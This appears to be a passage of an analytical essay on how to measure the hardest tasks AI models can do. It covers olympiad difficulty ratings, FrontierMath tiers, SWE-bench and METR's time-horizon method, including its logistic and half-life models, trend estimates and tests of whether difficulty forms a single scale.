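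Generalizing from four problems to the whole level is riskier. If a quarter of all level-6 problems were completely beyond GPT-5, a random set of four would still contain none of those about 32% of the time. Because the sample was small, Epoch AI added 15 problems of about the same level from the harder half of HMMT, a student-run tournament. GPT-5 scored 78% on them and solved 14 at least once. If a quarter of such problems were beyond it, it would solve at least 14 of 15 only about 8% of the time.

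Epoch AI notes that other models, including the smaller GPT-5-mini, solved the remaining HMMT problem. That shows something about what AI models in general can do, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 can solve the problem. The same applies at level 7, where the claim is only that some model had solved each of the five problems. If two models each solve a different half of a set, every problem in it has been solved, even though neither model could solve them all. Better evidence is that the experimental models solved all three of the IMO's level-7 problems in their only attempt, so developers had already found a way to build models that solve problems at this level.

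Later results supported the argument as a forecast. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on both the new AIME and the new HMMT, and 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on that exam.

But if the distinction between reliability and capability matters for forecasting, problems that no model had ever solved should have taken much longer to solve. MathArena's problem sets allow a rough check. In August 2025, its researchers tested the leading models on hard problems from that year's competitions. They put 12 problems that every model failed into a set called Apex, and 48 that at least one model failed into the Apex Shortlist. By May 2026, the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. The lower score on Apex is what Epoch AI's reasoning would predict,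 but models still solved most of the Apex problems within nine months.

This comparison has two weaknesses. With 12 problems, the standard error on a score of 80% is about 12 percentage points, so the difference between the two sets could be chance. Both sets also use problems from 2025, so models trained since then may have seen published solutions. Still, the comparison suggests that a score of zero is weak evidence that models will take a long time to start solving such problems.

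### The level-8 problem that the public model missed

Epoch AI also tested the version of Deep Think that Google had released to the public. It chose two problems from the 2024 IMO whose answers were easy to check, Problem 5 at level 8 and Problem 6 at level 9. The model failed all ten runs on each problem.

The failures on Problem 6 fitted the pattern, but those on Problem 5 didn't. The experimental Deep Think had solved both level-8 problems at the 2025 IMO in a single attempt, and Epoch AI had concluded that models might have nearly saturated this level.

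One explanation is that these were different models. Google calls the public version a variation of the one that took the contest, and reports that it scored 61% on the 2025 IMO, compared with 83% for the contest model. The ten runs were meant to make up for this weakness. If the public model had a 30% chance of solving Problem 5 on each run, it would fail all ten less than 3% of the time, so this explanation requires the model to be very weak on that problem.

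The width of the levels probably matters too. Level 8 covers MOHS ratings from 20 to 35. Chen rates the 2024 Problem 5 at 35, the top of that range, and Problem 6 at 40, the bottom of level 9. So Problem 5 is one step from Problem 6 on Chen's scale, closer than it is to the easiest problems in its own level. Chen adds that the fifth problem of an IMO has a reputation for being unexpectedly tricky, and that many of them end up with a 35. If the 2025 level-8 problems were nearer the easy end, as Epoch AI's essay implies, solving them is consistent with failing the 2024 Problem 5.

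An older result makes the level numbers look even less dependable. At the 2024 IMO, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, working partly in a formal language that a computer can check. Chen rated the six problems 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40. The systems solved the three rated below 35 and also Problem 6, the level-9 problem that the public Deep Think later missed ten times. They took two to three days, far longer than contestants get, and were built for this kind of mathematics. Epoch AI's zero at level 9 therefore applies to language models writing ordinary proofs in 2025, not to all AI systems.

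The ten failures are more useful than the experimental model's success for judging what a released model can do, because a company's best internal system can set the record at a difficulty level months before customers have anything comparable.

### Perfect scores at the 2026 IMO

A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI models got perfect scores at the July 2026 IMO, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu said it had to submit its model's solutions to the organisers for grading, with no human help during the test. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

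The investor Deedy Das tested four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, on the same problems outside the official process, and reported a score of 42 out of 42 for each.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a more informative test, because Claude Opus 5 wrote four separate solutions to each problem, without tools. Three AI models marked the solutions against rubrics, and a solution counted as correct only if all three agreed. All 24 solutions passed. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. One of the 24 attempts used up its output limit and was rerun at a lower effort setting.

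This gives some evidence about reliability on the hardest problems as well as on the whole test. It isn't conclusive for any one problem, since a model with an 85% chance of solving it would still succeed in all four attempts about half the time.

Different kinds of scores are easy to mix up. For example, the software company Cline ran each model several times on the 2026 IMO and kept its best score on each problem. The sum of those six scores could reach 42 even if the model failed most of its runs, so it shouldn't be listed in the same table as a score from one attempt.

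The contestants' marks give a rough idea of which 2026 problems were hardest. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that the United States team, which came second, earned all 42 points on each of Problems 1 and 4 but only 27 on Problem 3, its lowest score. Australia, which came 28th, earned 4 points on Problem 3 and 7 on Problem 6, according to the IMO. The marks on Problem 3 resemble what Chen describes for a problem rated 40 or above, on which experienced teams may do well but none should get full marks.

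Average marks can be a misleading measure of difficulty, however, because contestants face three problems at a time. Chen's example is the 2017 IMO, where the average mark was 2.3 out of 7 on Problem 2 and 0.04 on Problem 3. He rates them equally hard, at 40. He thinks Problem 2 took so much time that few students seriously tried Problem 3, which he has since seen many students solve on its own. Anthropic gave Opus 5 one problem at a time, so it couldn't lose marks this way.

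The models with perfect scores solved all six problems, so they solved the hardest one, whichever it was. We would need a difficulty rating for that problem to know whether solving it counts as a success at level 9.

### Why competitions have a ceiling

A teenager has to be able to solve a competition problem in an exam. IMO contestants are under 20 and have four and a half hours for three problems. Chen's scale formally continues to 60, but he calls problems at 55 unsuitable for a timed exam, often because the solution takes too long to write out. Problems at 60 are ones that no school student could solve in the time, such as a result from a student research programme whose proof fills a 15-page paper. He gives no rating to deep theorems such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

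Organisers can make a contest harder from one year to the next only within these limits, but professional research has no such limit. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* contrasts a contest that lasts nine hours with research problems that can take nine years. It also cites mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that as a new undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help research mathematicians.

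When a model solves every problem in a contest, its score gives only a lower limit on its frontier, so 42 out of 42 can't show whether Opus 5 is stronger than the models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Contests that require only a final answer reached this point earlier. According to MathArena, the AIME and HMMT no longer distinguish the leading models, though they are still useful for testing smaller ones.

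Once models reach a test's ceiling, the test can still separate them by how much each success costs or how clearly they write, but not by how hard a problem they can solve. For example, the human judges of the 2026 USAMO found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models.

To get above the ceiling, MathArena now takes questions from new research papers. Its ArXivMath test turns results in the papers' abstracts into questions with a definite answer. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on it in May 2026. By July, Anthropic had reported 90.8% for Opus 5 on the June edition, so this test is nearing its ceiling too. Scores were much lower on ArXivLean, which asks for proofs of research results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The best score there was 17% in May. Some of its problems could require thousands of lines of code, so the low score partly reflects how much work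 it takes to write a formal proof.

### FrontierMath, tier by tier

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, starts at roughly the difficulty where competitions stop. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The original test had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 as examples and kept the other 338 private for scoring. Models can run code while they work, and a program checks the final answer.

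*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Grok 4 scored 2%, one problem out of 48, although technical errors spoiled eight of its attempts. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, or six problems, in two separate runs, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that it didn't solve all the same problems both times. A single-run score can therefore be quite stable even when the solved problems change.

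After that, scores rose quickly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revised version that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the revised version. In September, OpenAI announced 98% for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release by the company noze, gives the figure as 97.6%. That matches 40 correct answers out of 41, the number of problems left for scoring if both public examples survived the revision. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

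The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, because faults in the old version caused some correct answers to be marked wrong. But corrections to 19 problems can't explain a rise from about 5% to nearly 100%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 items, which could give its models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of one. It solved 25% of the items OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it didn't, a difference Epoch AI didn't consider statistically significant. This access hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra's result, because the model missed only one problem and so must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones too.

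The table compares three models' results in the lower tiers and in Tier 4. The Fable 5 figures come from Digital Applied (2026), which took at least the first from a secondary leaderboard.

| Model | Test version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | about 87% | about 88% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved Tier 4 problems at half the rate it solved those in the lower tiers, a difference about three times its standard error. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4 Pro and absent for Fable 5, though with so few Tier 4 problems, Fable 5's true rate there could easily be five or ten percentage points lower. The tier labels therefore helped predict where Gemini 3 Pro would fail, but they are almost no help in predicting which problems Fable 5 will miss. What makes a problem hard for Fable 5 seems to differ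 from what the designers had in mind when they assigned the tiers.

Tier 4 is also limited to problems with known answers that a program can check and a specialist could work out in days, so saturating it does not mean that research mathematics is solved. In June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release, the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) described it as the most scrupulous mathematics test that AI had yet taken. Models have since gone beyond tests of this kind, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems, something no benchmark of problems with known answers could have measured.

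### Harder versions of a coding test

Software tests have followed a similar path, with harder versions serving as higher levels. In SWE-bench, a model must fix real faults in existing programs. Its Verified version has 500 problems that human engineers confirmed to be solvable, while SWE-bench Pro uses larger changes that affect several files. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on Verified and 79.2% on Pro, up from 69.2% on Pro for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The newer model is therefore close to the ceiling on Verified but still has some room to improve on Pro.

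Pro is also designed to limit models' exposure to public solutions, so part of the 17-point gap may come not from difficulty but from leaked answers that raise scores on Verified, though the two scores aren't enough to work out how much.

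## Time horizons: difficulty at a fixed success rate

A frontier on a scale of expert-rated difficulty levels is hard to interpret because the steps between levels may not be equal. METR instead labels each task with the time skilled people need to complete it, which gives a frontier in minutes or hours. METR calls this frontier a *time horizon* and usually states it at a 50% success rate.

### From timed tasks to a curve

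*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

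To label each task with a length, METR paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and recorded over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the label is two hours. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks. People failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and the labels exclude those failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes their rate of growth.

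Each AI model then attempts every task several times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and tasks with graded scores have a pass mark set to match human performance.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, P is the predicted chance of success, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each model has two fitted parameters, the horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and P is 50%.

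The formula resembles the Rasch model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Unlike in the Rasch model, the difficulties come from people's working times, so METR can place a new AI model on the scale without results from any other. Each AI model also has its own slope, whereas discrimination in item response theory is a property of the item. Two models' curves can therefore cross, as those of the imaginary models A and B did.

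### Horizons at other success rates

With natural logarithms, the formula is the same as P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Setting P to a chosen success rate p and solving for t gives the p-horizon:

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, a tenth of its 50% horizon, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25 at p = 0.8, and 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099. The horizon drops to 18 minutes at 90% and 20 seconds at 99%.

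The slope matters as much as h here. A second model with the same 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of three hours, so it is the better choice for routine work. But on a 48-hour task, it has a 20% chance of success, compared with 30% for the first model.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The two horizons grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days. The choice of success rate therefore has little effect on the measured growth rate, but it greatly changes how long a task someone can safely hand over to a model.

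METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The 20-second figure in the example illustrates the difficulty, because it relies on the logistic curve keeping its shape far from the tasks that determined h.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person takes to do the task, though people often think it means the model can work unattended for two hours. METR says in its FAQ that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

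A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's example is GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run of about a third, failed on every run of another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who tries again after a failure will often be repeating a task the model can't do.

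A long task has to be one connected piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The people whose times determine a task's length are also new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore be labeled as anything from a 100-minute task to a six-hour one. The AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is closer to what a new contractor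 does in two hours than to what an experienced employee does.

The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and notes that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. So an eight-hour horizon on these tasks doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in any given job.

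### How much the horizon adds to the average

A model's average score nearly determines its 50% time horizon. Lewis plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the share of METR's tasks that each model solved, and found almost a straight line. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points in average score.

The method itself makes this relationship likely. Suppose the tasks' lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, the range of the 2025 set. That range spans 16.7 doublings, so each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks. When a model's horizon doubles and its slope stays the same, its success curve moves one doubling to the right, and its average score rises by about 6 percentage points. This estimate is closer to Lewis's figure than one would expect from such a rough assumption. The real tasks aren't spread perfectly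 evenly, and Lewis finds a slight bend in the line at a score of about 25%, where the single-step tasks run out.

Two models with the same average score can still have different time horizons if their slopes differ. Because the slope is fitted separately for each model, the fit depends on both the number of tasks the model solved and their combined log length, so which tasks it solved matters, unlike in the Rasch model. Models A and B both averaged 60%, but fitting this kind of curve gives 50% frontiers at about band 3.5 for A and band 4 for B. Lewis's near-straight line suggests that real models' slopes usually differ too little for this to happen often.

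Because the slope of the fitted curve is free to vary, a model's 50% horizon can fall even when its average score rises. Lewis reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The horizon, then, mostly makes the result easier to interpret. Someone who hasn't seen METR's tasks can't interpret an average of 70% on them, but can get at least a rough idea of the work involved from a horizon of five hours. The formula also predicts the success rate for a task of any length, which an average can't do.

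Time horizons also make results on different sets of tasks easier to compare. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Average scores on the two sets aren't comparable, because the mix of tasks changed. The horizons are in the same units, but they still depend on which tasks are chosen. Some stayed close, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which went from 56 to 60 minutes. But GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon for GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6.

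Measuring progress in hours or minutes can also mislead about the size of an advance. Lewis gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than the total gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two-second horizon and Opus 4.5.

Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, steady progress in ability would produce an exponential rise in the horizon. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this is right, and the gaps between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index have the same problem. Hours are the natural unit for deciding which tasks to give a model, but they are a poor basis for claiming that one model is "twice as capable" as another.

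### Does a model fail at a constant rate?

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered an explanation simple enough to test. Suppose that a long task is a chain of steps, that failing any step ruins the whole task, and that the risk is the same for every minute of human work. Then

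P = (1/2)^(t/h)

and the 50% horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom. A model with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. This would also explain why a model that can do an eight-hour task can't simply do two of them in a row and call it a 16-hour task.

The account needs only one number per model, the 50% horizon h, which determines all the other horizons. The horizon at success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For a 12-hour horizon, the two curves give quite different results at high success rates.

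| Success rate wanted | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |

The two predictions differ even more on very long tasks. On a 120-hour task, a constant failure rate gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, while the logistic curve gives one in five. This difference matters more than the ones in the table to anyone worried about a model occasionally succeeding at something dangerous.

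Ord fitted the constant-rate curve to the 2025 results by eye and judged it about as good as METR's overall, better for some models and worse for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the 0.32 implied by a constant rate, given the noise. Human success fell more slowly than a constant rate implies. People succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. People may be better than models at noticing and repairing their mistakes, although Ord points out that mixing stronger and weaker people in one curve would produce the same pattern.

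Later analyses found a slower fall for AI models too, and in 2026 Ord changed position and concluded that models' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that success curves can't establish such a decline. Ord's earlier footnote warning about mixtures also applies to tasks.

Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its average success rate is then 75% at one hour, 62% at two, 52% at four and 47% at eight. The decline slows because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the group with the 100-hour half-life. Anyone looking only at these averages would wrongly conclude that the model becomes more reliable as it works.

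Repeated runs provide information that the curve lacks. If the failure rate is constant within each task, doubling the number of runs should lower the chance of complete success as much as doubling the task length. For example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. In the imaginary example, both are 62%. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length and the runs are independent.

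In METR's data for the five frontier models in the first release, Zhao found that requiring two successes lowered the success rate less than doubling the task length did. This is evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or declines over the course of a task. With Time Horizon 1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao also cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. A constant failure rate would shorten it by a factor of four.

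These results have two possible explanations. Models may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because errors build up. Or the time a task takes humans may only loosely measure its difficulty for a model, so that a model is nearly certain to succeed at some tasks of a given length and nearly certain to fail at others. GPT-5's results in thirds fit the second explanation well. Zhao's analysis can't distinguish between them because METR's data never include the same task at several lengths. For now, Ord's rule of a third is best treated as a rough guide, and a measured 80% horizon is better where one exists.

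### The trend from 2019 to 2026

In the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues reported that the leading models' 50% horizon had risen from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. They noticed that o3 was well above the line, a hint that progress had already sped up.

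Time Horizon 1.1 made the hint stronger.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old results for GPT-2 to GPT-3.5) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The rows show that the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which steepened the line. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The columns show that growth has been faster in recent years on either set of tasks, so the change of tasks can't fully explain the faster growth.

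Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration may still come from the way METR combined single-step and long tasks. The long tasks may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the single-step tasks do. If so, steady progress would look faster once models had moved past the single-step tasks, which happened at about the time the trend line steepens. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which is another reason not to treat every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step.

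Meanwhile, the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In May 2026, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set a limit. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on the general trend and information from Anthropic as well as the test.

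METR extended the scale in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original paper's doubling time of seven months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended.

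Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month. The horizon would reach a month in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

### Tasks that need judgment

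The November update also included work whose quality a program can't check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results cannot be placed on the curve. A score of zero on evaluation design means that the models' success rate was low on that kind of work, but without easier and harder versions of the task, we cannot tell how far they are from succeeding. The olympiad results showed that a score of zero can rise quickly.

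The gap has a plausible explanation, however. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is less suited to teaching a model to choose a promising research direction, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's main tasks all have automatic scoring, so they come from the part of the work where models should improve fastest.

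Kwa and colleagues had looked for this problem in 2025. They rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is more reassuring about how fast time horizons are growing than about how long they are, and even the messy tasks had automatic scoring.

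### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can measure success on the work their staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) did this for AI research, and Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon included similar figures. The horizons were far shorter than METR's.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal time horizons with METR's scale at an 80% success rate. METR hadn't measured these models, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's other ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with six or seven hours on METR's scale.

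The twelve-minute horizon seems very low for agents that do so much of OpenAI's work, largely because it is measured at an 80% success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If both figures describe the same kind of work, a logistic curve through them has a slope of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. Such a shallow curve would mean that the agents are useful on tasks of a few hours even though they are unreliable on tasks of 15 minutes.

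Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than any benchmark. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and those tend to be tidy. METR's own evidence supports this, as agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

Differences in how the human times were measured may explain another part of the gap. If the companies' task lengths are the times their own experienced staff would need, they aren't comparable with METR's, which come from outsiders. The 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times would then account for much of a 33-fold gap, even if the models were equally capable.

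Critics have also suggested to Naam that some internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of tasks at every length had no solution, the earlier model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have to solve 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall from 72 minutes to about 22, while its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 8.3. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

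A single internal horizon also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen reports 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for complex coding of inference systems, the software that runs finished models. The company-wide figure depends on how often staff request each kind of work, just as an average score depends on the mix of problems.

That dependence makes the internal trend hard to interpret. Naam notes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest, and treats this as evidence that forecasts of rapid progress are wrong. It could be, but OpenAI said in its September report that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If people respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability. Rerunning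 a fixed set of internal tasks with each new model would show how much of the slow growth comes from harder tasks.

In the same September report, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at an 80% success rate, because the curve through OpenAI's two figures gives about a 20% chance of success on a task of three working days. At that rate, a company that runs agents all day would see many successes on such tasks.

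## Whether difficulty forms a single scale

"The hardest problem a model can solve" has a clear meaning only if problems can be ranked by difficulty and a model that solves one problem usually solves the easier ones. Within one kind of work, roughly the same problems seem to be hard for different AI models. This ranking often differs from the one people would give, and it becomes less clear when a test mixes different skills.

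### A perfect order and a likely order

Statisticians call the strict version of this assumption a Guttman scale, where a model that solves an item always solves every easier item. The grid shows four imaginary models on five items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Item 1 (easiest) | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
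| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

D, E and F fit a Guttman scale, in which a model that solves an item also solves every easier one. Five right-or-wrong answers can form 32 patterns, but only six fit the scale. If every model followed one of those six, a model's average score would determine the hardest item it solved, and vice versa, because a model with three right answers must have solved items 1, 2 and 3.

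G also has three right answers, but it solved the hardest item and missed two easy ones. Changing the difficulty labels can't produce an order that fits both models, because D solved item 2 and missed item 5, while G did the reverse.

Since models answer with some randomness, nobody expects a perfect Guttman scale. The probabilistic version is the Rasch formula, which gives each model one ability and each item one difficulty. Suppose item 5 is two units harder than item 2 and G's ability is midway between them. G has a 73% chance of solving item 2 and a 27% chance of solving item 5. It will solve only item 2 about 53% of the time and only item 5 about 7% of the time, so a single row in which a model solves only the harder item is weak evidence against a single scale.

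A repeated pattern is better evidence. Under the Rasch formula, when a model solves exactly one of items 2 and 5, that item is item 2 in 88% of cases, whatever the model's ability. If some models usually solve only item 2 and others usually solve only item 5, a single order of difficulty can't describe them all.

FrontierMath provides a milder violation of a single scale. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives rough figures for two Gemini 3 models. One had solved about 40% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of those in Tier 4, and the other about 60% and 5%. Tier 4 was harder for both models, but which model did better depends on the tier. METR's formula can describe this pattern, but the Rasch formula can't.

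### When repeated runs agree

On METR's tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every run of about a third and failed on every run of another third. With an even chance of success on each run, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's consistency on these tasks seems at first to be evidence against a single difficulty scale.

A single scale of difficulty for AI could still exist if other models find the same third of the problems easy and the same third hard.

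Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement across 228 tasks and 26 AI models in METR's data. They started from a version of METR's formula that gives every model the same slope. It predicts that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs will be unanimous, with every run succeeding or every run failing, but 83% actually were. The predicted figure is already high because many tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a given model.

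The extra agreement has two possible causes. A task may be easier or harder for all AI models than its length suggests, which is compatible with a single scale. Or one model may be unusually good or bad at one task, perhaps because its training data included similar code. That would not fit a single scale, because the model's ability and the task's difficulty would no longer be enough to predict the result.

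Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from the one its length implies. It also allows an AI model's runs on the same task to be correlated even after accounting for ability and difficulty. With an even chance of success on average and a correlation of 0.5, six runs would all succeed or all fail 45% of the time, compared with 3% if the runs were independent.

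The 83% figure doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from each source. One condition Nguyen and Fithian list for a valid time horizon is that one ability per model and one difficulty per task are enough. They assume this condition and test others. A direct test would compare their fit with one that gives each model two or more abilities.

### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. In the simpler of their two models,

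log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

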